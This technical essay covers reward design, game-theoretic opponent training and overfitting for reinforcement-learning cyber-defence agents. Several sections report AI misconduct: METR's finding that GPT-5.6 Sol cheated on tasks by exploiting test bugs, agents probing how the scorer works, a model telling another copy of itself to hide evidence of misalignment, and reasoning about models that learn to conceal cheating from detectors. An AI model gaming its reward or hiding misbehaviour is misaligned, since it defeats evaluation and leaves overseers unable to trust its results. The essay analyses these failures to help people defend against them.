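Suppose a system has submitted two proofs and two patches, all correct and at full value, for 16 points. It now has a possibly wrong patch for a different flaw. If the patch is correct, submitting it adds 6 points. If it is wrong, r falls to 0.8 and the multiplier to 0.9984, a loss of about 0.03 points. Submitting it therefore raises the expected score if the patch has more than about a 0.4% chance of being right.

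This threshold rises only slightly with more wrong submissions, peaking at about 8% after six and then falling. For a patch submitted just before the deadline, when it is worth 3 points, the peak is about 14%.

This scoring was defensible for a research contest, where audits could disqualify a team that abused the rules. It would be a poor training reward, because it would teach an agent to submit patches with an estimated 90% chance of failing, and a volunteer maintainer would soon stop reading them. A patch that built correctly but broke the program's functional tests scored nothing and left the accuracy figure unchanged, because developers often fix such patches after seeing the test results.

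The scoring of bundles handled uncertainty more sensibly, because it gave a system a reason to estimate whether its patch worked before linking it to a proof. Linking a full-value proof to a working patch for the same flaw earned 4 extra points. If the patch didn't work, the bundle lost 1 point, so linking raised the expected score only if the patch had more than a 20% chance of working, ignoring the accuracy multiplier. If the patch worked but fixed a different flaw, the bundle lost 4 points.

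### When the scoring rule decides the result

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the metric it normally reports. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. On its software tasks, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

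| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets past the checker. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

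METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Judging by other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it thinks the model is not far ahead of its competitors. It notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

In a training loop, the choice of row also determines the reward. If cheating counts as success, the model learns to cheat. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in a separate cyber evaluation seemed to act mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

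### Countermeasures and what they cost

The quickest check, which Price and colleagues recommend, is to work out before training what simple strategies would score, such as doing nothing, only defending, only attacking, or mixing the two. This takes an afternoon, but it catches only the tricks that somebody thinks of. It also needs realistic assumptions about the opponent. For example, an idle system's 200 points per round look harmless if the designer assumes that attacks usually succeed, but they are very attractive to an agent if attacks rarely succeed.

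An independent outcome measure, such as the ground truth score from Yawning Titan, can show when an agent earns a high reward without doing the job. Hicks and colleagues want evaluators to look at how often red attacks, which hosts it attacks and where blue acts, as well as the average reward. For real software, somebody has to build such a measure, as the Cyber Grand Challenge organisers did when they wrote reference attacks for the qualifying round. If designers keep choosing the agent that scores best on the independent measure, that measure gradually becomes another optimisation target.

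Giving zero reward for rule-breaking is METR's usual rule applied to training, and *GPT-Red*'s validity checks serve a similar purpose. It works only as well as the detector. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability s, and a cheat always succeeds unless the detector catches it, with probability d. Cheating still pays if

1 − d > s

If honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, the detector has to catch more than 90% of cheats for cheating to get less reward on average. The requirement is strictest on hard tasks, where the incentive to cheat is also greatest. GRPO makes this worse, because one undetected cheat in a group of failures gets the same large advantage as a rare honest success. False alarms also penalise unusual but legitimate solutions.

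Penalising detected cheats lowers the detection rate needed to make honesty the better strategy. If the detector catches 80% of cheats and honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, a penalty of 0.125 gives cheating and honesty the same expected reward, and a larger penalty favours honesty. But a harsh penalty makes false alarms more harmful and gives the agent more reason to avoid detection.

Somebody should also read the highest-scoring episodes, since a successful reward hack is likely to be among them. This takes expert time, which is presumably why nobody had examined how the runs behind *CTF-Dojo* found their flags. Reading only the top episodes can miss a common trick that adds a little to every score, so it also helps to read a random sample. The AI Cyber Challenge combined automatic checks with audits after each round, some of them done by people.

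Rotating scorers makes it harder for an agent to learn the quirks of any one of them. The AI Cyber Challenge did something similar. A patch had to stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers had found for that flaw, so no team knew the full test in advance. According to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), an account by one of the finalists, this encourages patches that fix the cause instead of filtering out one particular input. But the difficulty of the test depends on who else enters, and a poor patch may pass if rivals find only one crashing input. In training, changing scorers also makes returns harder to compare over time and harder for the critic to predict.

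Keeping a fixed scorer secret is less promising. The Cyber Grand Challenge organisers didn't tell teams exactly how they measured performance, partly to prevent gaming, so some teams guessed and optimised for the wrong thing. Price and colleagues now advise making metrics transparent. Secrecy would probably work even less well against a learning agent, which can learn what the scorer rewards from thousands of scored attempts.

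### Why penalising one trick can teach another

Penalising one behaviour lowers its return but doesn't change the returns of the others. Suppose an agent earns 6 points for a patch that passes its tests. A genuine repair passes 20% of the time, deleting the vulnerable feature passes 60% of the time, and suppressing every error passes 50% of the time. The expected returns are 1.2, 3.6 and 3.0 points. If the designer penalises deletion enough to deter it, suppressing errors becomes the best policy and still earns more than a genuine repair. Better tests would lower the return of both tricks, and easier tasks would raise the return of genuine repair.

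Something similar happened in the Cyber Grand Challenge, although people made the choices. The organisers limited the number of attacks so that teams couldn't slow rivals by flooding them with traffic, and one team used infinite loops instead. The round of zero availability was meant to discourage needless patching. In interviews afterwards, teams suggested that it had also led some to delay patches and to avoid replacing a program a second time, which is harmful if the first patch broke something.

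The most worrying trick an agent can learn is to hide its cheating. If a penalty applies only when a detector catches the cheating, hiding it improves the return as much as stopping, and may be easier to learn. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure to hide intentions there.

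METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less cheating, since that model might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI reported include attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean either that training worked or that the cheating became harder to detect. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't distinguish these, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

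## Choosing opponents so that strategies do not narrow

A blue agent with a sensible reward and an accurate scorer can still learn only one strategy, because it learns whatever earns reward against its opponents. Roughly from least to most resource-intensive, designers can train it against a scripted opponent, the opponent's latest version, a pool of past versions, a population trained side by side, or a computed mixture of opponents. A small game shows what each option achieves.

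### A game with three attacks

Red chooses one of three attacks and blue chooses one of three defences. Each stands for a complete policy, such as a trained neural network. The table gives blue's average return, and red gets the negative of it, so the game is zero-sum.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| D2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| D3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A best response is the policy that does best against a fixed opponent or a fixed mixture of opponents. Blue's best response to A1 is D1, and red's best response to D1 is A3. Every defence used alone scores −1 against some attack.

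Blue does better by choosing at random. If it plays each defence a third of the time, its average return is (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0 against A1 and also 0 against the other two attacks. If Red plays each attack a third of the time, every defence likewise has an average return of 0. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, and the value of the game is 0.

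If u(p, A) is blue's return when it plays mixture p against attack A, and v is the value of the game, then

exploitability of p = v − (the lowest u(p, A) over all attacks A)

D1 has an exploitability of 0 − (−1) = 1. A half-and-half mixture of D1 and D2 returns 0, 0.5 and −0.5 against the three attacks, so its exploitability is 0.5. An equal mixture of all three defences has an exploitability of 0.

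Published figures don't all use this formula, so readers need to check each paper's definition of exploitability before comparing results. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of methods for large games, note that "exploitability" often means the sum of what both players could gain by switching. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, use the larger of the two gains, and Miles counts only red's. When D1 meets A1, blue can't gain by switching, but red gains 2 points by moving to A3. All three definitions therefore give 2, while the formula above gives D1 an exploitability of 1.

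### A scripted opponent

If red always plays A1, blue learns D1 and scores 1, the highest return in the table. Blue's learning curve and final score look perfect, but no policy in this game is more exploitable than always playing D1. A scripted red is still the simplest choice, because it needs no training.

CAGE 2 works this way, using scripted attackers. The organisers' analysis, *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, found that blue's strategy varied with the red agent it faced. The most capable entries used hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level policy chooses which of several lower-level policies acts. Such a defender can learn a separate response to each script, which works well as long as the next attacker resembles one of the scripted ones.

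### The latest opponent

The next option is to let red learn too, and train each side against the other's current version. Suppose blue starts with D2 and red with A1, so blue's return is −1. Each side in turn learns its best response:

| Update | Who learns | New policy | Blue's return before | Blue's return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue | D1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | Red | A3 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | Blue | D3 | −1 | 1 |
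| 4 | Red | A2 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | Blue | D2 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | Red | A1 | 1 | −1 |

Each update gains the learning side 2 points, the largest gain possible in this game. After six updates both sides are back where they started, and blue's exploitability has been 1 throughout. Smaller updates slow this cycling but don't generally stop it.

Blue also forgets how to beat A1, scoring 1 against it after the first update, 0 after the third and −1 after the fifth. Blue's reward does not discourage this, because red has stopped using A1 by then. In a neural network, training on new exercises overwrites the weights that produced the old behaviour. Bighashdel and colleagues trace both problems to earlier research on co-evolution, in which programs evolve populations against each other. A population would lose a trait that seemed useless and later need it again, so researchers built archives of old strategies.

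Strategy collapse can happen even faster. Suppose blue already plays an equal mixture of D1, D2 and D3 and trains against A1. Its average return is 0, so D1 has an advantage of 1, D2 of −1 and D3 of 0, and a policy-gradient method makes D1 more likely. If each batch raised D1's probability by a fifth, the point at which PPO's usual clipping range removes the incentive to raise it further, that probability would rise from 33% to over 99% in six batches.

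This happens because a mixture's return against a fixed opponent is a weighted average of its parts' returns, so at least one part does as well as the mixture or better. Blue therefore gains nothing by staying unpredictable against a fixed opponent. Many PPO implementations add a small reward for randomness, called an entropy bonus. It delays the collapse, but blue doesn't learn the right proportions from it. Those proportions are equal in this example only because the game is symmetrical.

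### A pool of past opponents

Designers can save old copies of the red agent and draw one at random for each exercise. Saving more copies takes little storage, but it leaves blue with less training against each one. With 50 saved copies, each appears in only about 2% of exercises.

In the example, blue's pool starts with A1, and then A3 joins it. Against the pair, D1 averages 0, D2 −0.5 and D3 0.5, so blue learns D3. Once A2 joins the pool, all three defences average 0, so switching between them no longer improves blue's average and the cycle stops.

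In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each side responds to the other's average past behaviour. In finite two-player zero-sum games, each side's average behaviour over its whole history is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, but its latest policy is not. Blue's last policy is still D1, D2 or D3, with an exploitability of 1, so a team that deploys only the final checkpoint loses most of the benefit of the pool.

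Training can also go wrong when the pool contains every attack that blue needs to practise against, but in the wrong proportions. Suppose red spent a long time on A1 and the pool holds eight near-copies of it, plus one A2 and one A3. D1 averages (8 + 0 − 1)/10 = 0.7 against this pool, so blue learns D1, even though A3 beats it every time.

### A population trained side by side

A population consists of several red agents and several blue agents trained at once. Each added agent requires more compute but doesn't necessarily add variety. If three red agents with the same reward all train against D1, they all learn A3, so three training runs produce only one distinct opponent.

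To make the agents differ, the designer can give them different rewards, such as the five that BT's offensive security team helped to design. The designer can also give them different opponents, so that some red agents train against the current defender and others against the whole collection. If a separate red agent keeps practising each of A1, A2 and A3, blue can't forget any of them. However, the designer still has to decide how often each one appears, and blue can overfit to those proportions just as it does with an uneven pool.

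### A computed mixture

The double oracle algorithm computes the proportions. Brendan McMahan, Geoff Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced it in 2003. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response. The algorithm works like this:

1. Start with a few policies for each side.
2. Play every blue policy against every red policy and record the average returns. This table is the restricted game.
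3. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, which gives each side a mixture of its listed policies.
4. Train a new policy for each side as a best response to the other side's mixture.
5. If either new policy does better than its side's current mixture, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the example, starting from D1 and A1, the algorithm goes through five rounds:

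| Round | Blue's list | Red's list | Blue's mixture | Value of the restricted game | New policy | Blue's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | A1 | D1 | 1 | A3 | 1 |
| 2 | D1 | A1, A3 | D1 | −1 | D3 | 1 |
| 3 | D1, D3 | A1, A3 | ⅓ D1, ⅔ D3 | ⅓ | A2 | ⅔ |
| 4 | D1, D3 | A1, A2, A3 | ⅔ D1, ⅓ D3 | −⅓ | D2 | ⅓ |
| 5 | D1, D2, D3 | A1, A2, A3 | ⅓ each | 0 | none | 0 |

Blue's score within the restricted game swings from 1 to −1 and back above zero, so it is a poor measure of progress. Blue's exploitability falls from 1 to 0, although in other games exploitability can rise temporarily. Eight near-copies of A1 would make no difference here, because the equilibrium would divide A1's share among them.

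To use the result, blue draws one policy at random before each exercise and keeps to it. The draw has to stay secret, because if red can work out from blue's early moves that blue drew D1, red can switch to A3. A full analysis would include such an adaptive attacker among red's policies, but the three columns above don't.

With exact best responses, the algorithm must stop, because each round before the last adds at least one new policy and a finite game has only finitely many. When it stops, no policy in the full game does better than the mixtures, so they form a Nash equilibrium of that game too. Bighashdel and colleagues add that the algorithm may have to list every policy first, as it did here. They also cite a proof that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of a partially observable stochastic game, under certain assumptions about how the algorithm breaks ties. In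 a large network game, the training budget runs out long before the algorithm stops.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, generalise the double oracle in three ways. The method estimates the returns in the table by simulation. It can use any approximate method to find new policies, including deep reinforcement learning. The learner can also train against a mixture other than the equilibrium of the restricted game.

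The last change helps because an early equilibrium can include very few policies. In round 2, red's mixture contains only A3, so the new blue policy never practises against A1. Lanctot's team gave every listed policy a minimum probability, which keeps old attacks in the training mix and makes the new policy more stable.

### When best responses are approximate

PSRO keeps a weaker form of the guarantee. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, it reaches an equilibrium in a finite game if it runs for enough rounds and training has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. The number of rounds needed can't be known in advance.

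In round 3, blue plays D1 a third of the time and D3 two thirds of the time. Suppose A2 requires a long sequence of correct actions and red's training never finds it. Red then chooses only between A1 and A3, and blue's return is ⅓ against both. Neither side finds an improvement, so the algorithm stops and blue appears unexploitable, even though A2 would reduce blue's return to −⅔.

Measured exploitability is therefore a lower bound on the true value, and a weaker search for a new attacker makes blue look better. Frans Oliehoek and colleagues proposed the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a pair of strategies that nobody has managed to improve on with the computing power available, which describes nearly every equilibrium in this field.

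Training best responses for cyber agents takes a lot of computation. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) speed it up with potential-based reward shaping. They also extend the double oracle to accept responses from several learning methods, so that researchers can evaluate different approaches to defence in one framework. Using several methods also makes the lower bound more informative, because one may find an attack that another misses.

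The BAE Systems work that Miles describes also used several response oracles and weighted its blue agents by their shares in a Nash equilibrium. It found responses with PPO in CAGE 2 and, in PrimAITE, with a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate policies. The outer loop depends only on how good a best response is, not on how it is found.

### Results on network games

Early uses of double oracle methods in machine-learned cyber defence addressed narrower problems. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) applied them to alert prioritisation, where a defender decides which security alerts to investigate and an attacker adapts to that choice. A linear program computed each side's mixture of strategies, and reinforcement learning found each side's response to the other's mixture. In the same year, Taha Eghtesad, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Aron Laszka used a double oracle for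 moving-target defence, in which the defender keeps changing the system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) extended the approach to a whole network. Its case study imitates Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign that US agencies say has compromised critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021. The simulated network is made up of Windows servers, including three domain controllers, and Red starts with control of 40% of the hosts. Blue can scan, clean, upgrade or block machines, or restore the network from a saved copy. The game is not zero-sum, because Blue earns points for the ordinary work that the machines complete.

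Training a best response is hard here because an action can target any subset of the devices. The DOAR method goes through the devices one at a time, uses a critic to rank the possible moves on each, samples from the best few and combines them into one action. This can miss attacks that work only when red targets two devices together, so DOAR finds a better response but not necessarily the best one.

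The resulting agents were tested against simple alternatives, including a "preset" defender that scans every 7 days and resets the network every 30. The table shows red's average return.

| Red agent | DOAR defender | No defence | Preset defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOAR | 1,328 | 1,274 | 840 |
| Random | 1,085 | 1,237 | 1,044 |
| No attack | 971 | 918 | 702 |

Against the DOAR defender, the DOAR attacker did better than attacking at random or not attacking, as it should near an equilibrium. But those are weak alternatives, so this doesn't show that the exploitability is low. Red scored 971 points without attacking, largely from the hosts it already held, so the trained attack added 357 points. The reported spread for two DOAR agents is only 0.001 points, so it almost certainly doesn't include variation between training runs.

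Red's return was also slightly higher against the DOAR defender than against no defence. The defender still did better than with no defence, with a return of −14.7 compared with −38.4, presumably because more work got done. When Lanier and Vorobeychik raised the value of work or the cost of defensive actions, the defender scanned less and tended to stop defending. An equilibrium depends on the reward, so finding one can't correct for anything the reward undervalues.

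In their 2026 follow-up, Lanier and Vorobeychik tried to make best responses practical to compute on larger networks. Their addition, MetaDOAR, learns which devices matter most and lets the agent act only on those. The number of devices it selects grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so the agent considers 4 at a time in a network of 10,000.

| Devices | MetaDOAR: average player utility per device | Best competing method |
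|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

MetaDOAR came first at every size, although the difference at 10 devices is far smaller than the error bars, and all the error bars come from only two training runs. A bigger problem is that the paper measures average utility in a game it defines as zero-sum, where the two sides' utilities always average to zero. A higher average therefore can't show that either side has become harder to exploit. The paper gives much stronger evidence that the method runs on 10,000 devices than that its agents are close to an equilibrium.

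### The cost of filling in the table

Step 2 takes more computing time as the lists grow. Fourteen policies on each side make 196 pairs, and each pair needs many simulated exercises. Solving the finished table takes milliseconds.

Lanier and colleagues save time by simulating only some pairs and predicting the rest with small neural networks, which they train on every earlier result. Their program favours pairs that the equilibrium is likely to use and whose prediction is uncertain. They prove that once every policy has played against each policy in the opponent's equilibrium mixture, errors in the remaining predictions can't affect how much either side could gain by switching within the lists. If the lists contain n_D and n_A policies, of which the equilibrium uses s_D and s_A, this takes

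n_D · s_A + n_A · s_D − s_D · s_A

pairs. With 21 policies on each side and an equilibrium that uses two from each, that is 80 of the 441 pairs. If the equilibrium uses 12 from each, it is 360. In the three-attack game it is all nine, so nothing is saved.

The method was tested over twelve rounds on two artificial games, with payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1. In Colonel Blotto, where two sides divide soldiers among several battlefields, it reached an exploitability of 0.082. Choosing pairs at random and filling the gaps with a constant gave 0.293. Simulating every pair gave 0.045, which is significantly better but took 784 simulated exercises instead of 256. In the other game, the method reached 0.024 and simulating every pair gave 0.036, a difference that could be due to chance.

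The security tests were smaller. On CyGym, each side had six policies, and the results for all but 11 pairs were already known. The method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one more pair, while random choice needed most of the 11. It did similarly well on a new game with seven policies per side, in which the hosts are language-model agents and red subverts them by hiding instructions in content they read. In both tests, exploitability means the gain from switching to another policy already in the game. No new attacker was trained against the resulting defender, so these figures measure how accurately the method solves a small table of payoffs, not how well the defender would resist a new attacker.

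### What carries over from Go and StarCraft

DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by always playing against its latest version, the same arrangement that leads to cycling in the three-attack game. This method probably worked because Go is much less circular. A stronger player usually beats nearly all weaker ones, so a version that beats the latest one tends to be better against other opponents too. AlphaZero also searched ahead before every move, which can correct some of the network's mistakes.

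Even so, self-play left weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported an attacking program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained mostly by self-play, in more than 97% of games. The attacker was poor at ordinary Go and won by leading the game into a type of position that KataGo misjudged. KataGo's results against strong players would not have revealed this weakness.

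StarCraft strategies are more circular, and DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) dealt with this by training a league of agents. Its main agents trained against themselves and past members of the league, and more often faced opponents they tended to lose to. Exploiter agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. Bighashdel and colleagues count AlphaStar among the successes of methods inspired by PSRO.

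The most useful ideas for a red-blue loop are to keep training against old opponents and to train some red agents only to beat the current defender. These exploiters matter even if blue's average score is excellent, as KataGo's defeat shows.

Self-play is harder to use in security games than in Go because the two sides are asymmetric. In Go, one network can play both colours, so each improvement immediately gives it a better opponent. Red and blue have different actions, observations and rewards, so they usually need separate networks, which may improve at very different speeds. Symmetry also makes it easier to judge how good a program is. If players swap colours, two perfect players should score 50% each, so a program that never scores below 50% against any opponent is unexploitable. In a cyber gym, researchers can't tell whether a return of −30 is good or bad until they have approximated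 an equilibrium.

Incomplete simulators are a more serious limit. A Go program trains on the real game, but a cyber simulator can leave out attacks that a real attacker has. Suppose one of these is a fourth attack, A4, which gives blue −1 against all three defences. The equal mixture then guarantees blue −1 instead of 0, and extra rounds of training only bring blue closer to the equilibrium of the simulated game, which lacks A4.

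CyGym addresses part of this by giving red a zero-day exploit, which blue doesn't know about. Both sides know the distribution that the exploit is drawn from, but only red knows which exploit it has. Blue can therefore prepare for unfamiliar exploits from that distribution, but not for kinds of exploit that the designers left out. A well-chosen mixture of opponents also doesn't help with unfamiliar networks.

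### Whether equilibrium play is too cautious

Real attackers have habits, and an equilibrium strategy does not exploit them. Suppose attackers use A1 80% of the time and A2 and A3 10% each. D1 then averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, while the equal mixture still averages 0. An organisation that sees the same commodity attacks every week could reasonably object to giving up 0.7 points per exercise to protect itself against an opponent it has never faced.

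The gain lasts only while attackers keep their habits. If they notice D1 and switch to A3, blue's return falls to −1. This is more likely with software defenders than with human ones, because an attacker who obtains a copy of a widely deployed agent can practise against it in private.

Blue doesn't have to choose between the extremes. The mixture from round 4 of the double oracle, ⅔ D1 and ⅓ D3, works well as a compromise:

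| Blue's strategy | Against the habitual attackers | Against the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.70 | −1 |
| ⅔ D1, ⅓ D3 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| Equal mixture | 0 | 0 |

The compromise keeps two thirds of the gain for one third of the risk. If blue assumes that attackers will either keep their habits or switch to the worst attack, the compromise beats the equal mixture when the chance that they keep their habits is above about 42%, and D1 is the best choice only above about 74%. Poker researchers developed this approach, known as a restricted Nash response, to exploit weak players without becoming easy to exploit.

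CyGym offers some evidence for the objection on the attacking side. Against the preset defender, which is predictable, the DOAR equilibrium attacker earned 840 points and a random attacker earned 1,044. With the zero-day exploit added, the DOAR attacker did better, earning 780 points to the random attacker's 539. The DOAR defender generally matched or beat the simple alternatives whichever attacker it faced. But CyGym did not train a separate defender against each attacker, so its results don't show how much return equilibrium play gives up.

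A stronger objection applies to games that aren't zero-sum, such as CyGym. Low exploitability there means that red can't gain much for itself by changing its attack. It doesn't limit how much blue could lose to an attacker with other motives, such as one who would accept a worse result for itself to cause more damage. Blue can protect itself against that case by also training against a red agent whose reward is the negative of blue's.

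## Overfitting to past exercises

Real networks change as computers join and leave, and attackers behave unpredictably, as King, Bowman and Huang (2025) point out in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

A trained agent can overfit to the attackers it trained against, the network it defended, or the simplifications in its simulator. In each case, it scores well in training and worse afterwards. But the causes differ, and fixing one usually doesn't fix the other two.

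### Fitting the attackers

A blue agent trained only against B-line can learn to guard B-line's usual route and neglect the rest of the network, because its training never penalises this neglect.

McFadden and colleagues measured overfitting in MiniCAGE. They trained each defender against one of three attackers (B-line, Meander or a mixture of the two), then tested it against all three. The table shows average scores, where zero is the best possible.

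| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The B-line defender lost 85 more points against Meander than against B-line. Part of this gap arose because Meander was harder for these agents, and even the defender trained against it lost 61 points. About 42 of the 85 points therefore reflect the harder opponent, and about 43 reflect overfitting to B-line.

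Mixed training improved the worst result from −104.1 to −79.2. McFadden and colleagues also report that the mixed defender beat both specialists against the mixture of attackers, but its lead over the B-line specialist was only 1.2 points, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Against B-line alone, the mixed defender lost about twice as many points as the B-line specialist.

A trained defender can do much worse against a new attacker even if that attacker has no new tools. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, tested two published CAGE 4 defenders against an attacker that had the standard attacker's actions but chose them with different probabilities. The new attacker took full control of machines faster, returned to machines it already held, and spent more of its time disrupting services. The average score of KEEP, a graph-based defender, fell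 from −187 to −1,116, and that of H-MARL Expert fell from −136 to −843. Nobody trained a defender against the new attacker for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of this sixfold loss is due to overfitting and how much is due to the new attacker being harder for any defender.

*Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021), by researchers at MITRE and the US National Security Agency, described the problem five years earlier. They trained a blue agent to defend a network of 10 machines from which red tried to steal a valuable file. Blue saw counts of events such as file transfers, remote logins and failed requests. It could isolate a machine or move it to another network, and it got the highest reward for trapping red in a fake network. With the best settings, blue learned to let red steal a fake file.

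The researchers then let red mix in harmless-looking actions of the kind ordinary users take. They report that this alone significantly degraded the defender's performance, which is plausible if blue had learned to recognise red by its event counts. However, the learning curve they show comes from a defender that trained against the deceptive attacker. That defender never found a suitable policy, and red stole the real file most of the time. Overfitting therefore doesn't fully explain the failure, since training against the new behaviour didn't fix it.

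### Recognising the attacker and switching to a specialist

If a specialist does best against the attacker it was trained against, one solution is to train several specialists and choose between them during the exercise. The hierarchical CAGE 2 entries did this with a selector that tried to identify the red agent. Four of the first six entries in the organisers' table in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* are hierarchical, and two are ensembles, which combine several separately trained policies. The winner, CardiffUni, had one policy for B-line, another for Meander, and a hand-written rule to choose between them.

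This was a fair way to win, since the organisers had published both scripts. But it means a high score partly reflects how well an entry tells two known scripts apart.

McFadden and colleagues' figures show how reliable the selector has to be. Suppose B-line and Meander are equally likely, and the selector picks the right specialist with probability q at the start of the exercise. The right specialist scores −40.0 on average and the wrong one −91.6, so the expected score is

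−40.0q − 91.6(1 − q)

The single policy trained on the mixture averages −59.7 over the two attackers. Switching therefore does better if q is above about 62%, which is easy to reach with two scripts this different.

Choosing the right specialist is much harder when the attacker is neither B-line nor Meander. King and colleagues created "sleepy" versions of both, which do nothing on half their turns and otherwise follow the usual script. Although these attackers should be easier to stop, CardiffUni mistook the sleepy Meander for B-line, chose the wrong specialist, and in the worst case scored 1,982% worse than before. If that figure refers to the 100-step game against Meander, its score fell from about −17 to about −345.

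King and colleagues' own defender scored about 50% better against the sleepy B-line than against the normal one, and about the same or slightly better against the sleepy Meander. They credit these results to its graph-based design. A simpler explanation is that it was one policy trained on both attackers, with no selector that could pick the wrong policy. Testing a single policy without a graph, trained on the same two attackers, would have helped distinguish these explanations, but they compared only their own defender and CardiffUni.

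An attacker can also change its behaviour partway through an exercise. One script, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) calls RedSwitch, switches from Meander to B-line. A selector that chooses a specialist only once, at the start, would then keep the wrong one for the rest of the exercise.

Specialising is reasonable against attackers that an organisation can name in advance and recognise early, such as familiar malware. The selector should keep checking its choice, and it needs a general policy to fall back on when no specialist matches the attacker. CardiffUni had only its two specialists to choose from.

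A specialist defender may not be better even against the attacker it trained against. When King and colleagues trained a defender only against Meander, it did slightly worse against Meander than one trained against both scripts. This contradicts the MiniCAGE result, and differences in training length or policy design could explain the discrepancy.

### When the attacker gains new actions

Training against more scripts doesn't prepare blue for an action that none of them contains. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) studied this case by giving red two new actions in CAGE 2. One floods a machine's services until they stop responding. The other is a stealthy exploit that blue's routine monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%.

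Nobody knew the best way to use these actions, so the researchers first trained a red agent to learn it. They rewarded it for progress through the stages of an attack, then tested it against two existing defenders, CardiffUni and KEEP. They measured success as the share of time steps in which red disrupted the operational server. For each case they trained four attackers and kept the best.

B-line and Meander never disrupted the server when CardiffUni defended it, but the learned attacker did so in 66% of time steps using only red's original actions. Against KEEP, the learned attacker never disrupted the server with those actions. Once red had new actions, it did so in 43% to 71% of time steps, depending on which new actions it had.

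The attacker's reward greatly affected the results. A red agent trained on the ordinary CAGE 2 reward succeeded in only 3% of steps against CardiffUni with the original actions. A tester who ran only this test would have concluded that CardiffUni was nearly safe.

The researchers then continued KEEP's training against a mixture of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. The table gives its average score over 1,000 exercises. Before this extra training, it scored −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander.

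| Red's new actions | Learned attacker, before | Learned attacker, after | B-line, after | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

KEEP recovered nearly all its losses against the learned attacker and kept most of its old skills. Potteiger and colleagues call the decrease against the old scripts marginal, which is fair compared with its gains of several hundred points, but in the worst case KEEP lost two-thirds more points against B-line than before. Its score of −24.9 would have been worse than 12 of the first 13 entries in the CAGE 2 organisers' table.

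The mixture presumably helped preserve those skills, but the experiment had no version without the old scripts, so the size of this effect is unknown. Potteiger and colleagues also do not report training a new attacker against the adapted defender. The results show that KEEP learned to stop one particular attacker that used the new actions. Another attacker might succeed by using the same actions differently.

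CardiffUni couldn't take part in this second stage because its hand-written selector needed major changes to work with the training method. This is a practical disadvantage of switching between specialists.

### Fitting the network

A small policy has fixed inputs and outputs for each machine. If the database server is always host 7, the policy can therefore learn to protect host 7 without learning anything about database servers, and it gets the same reward as if it had.

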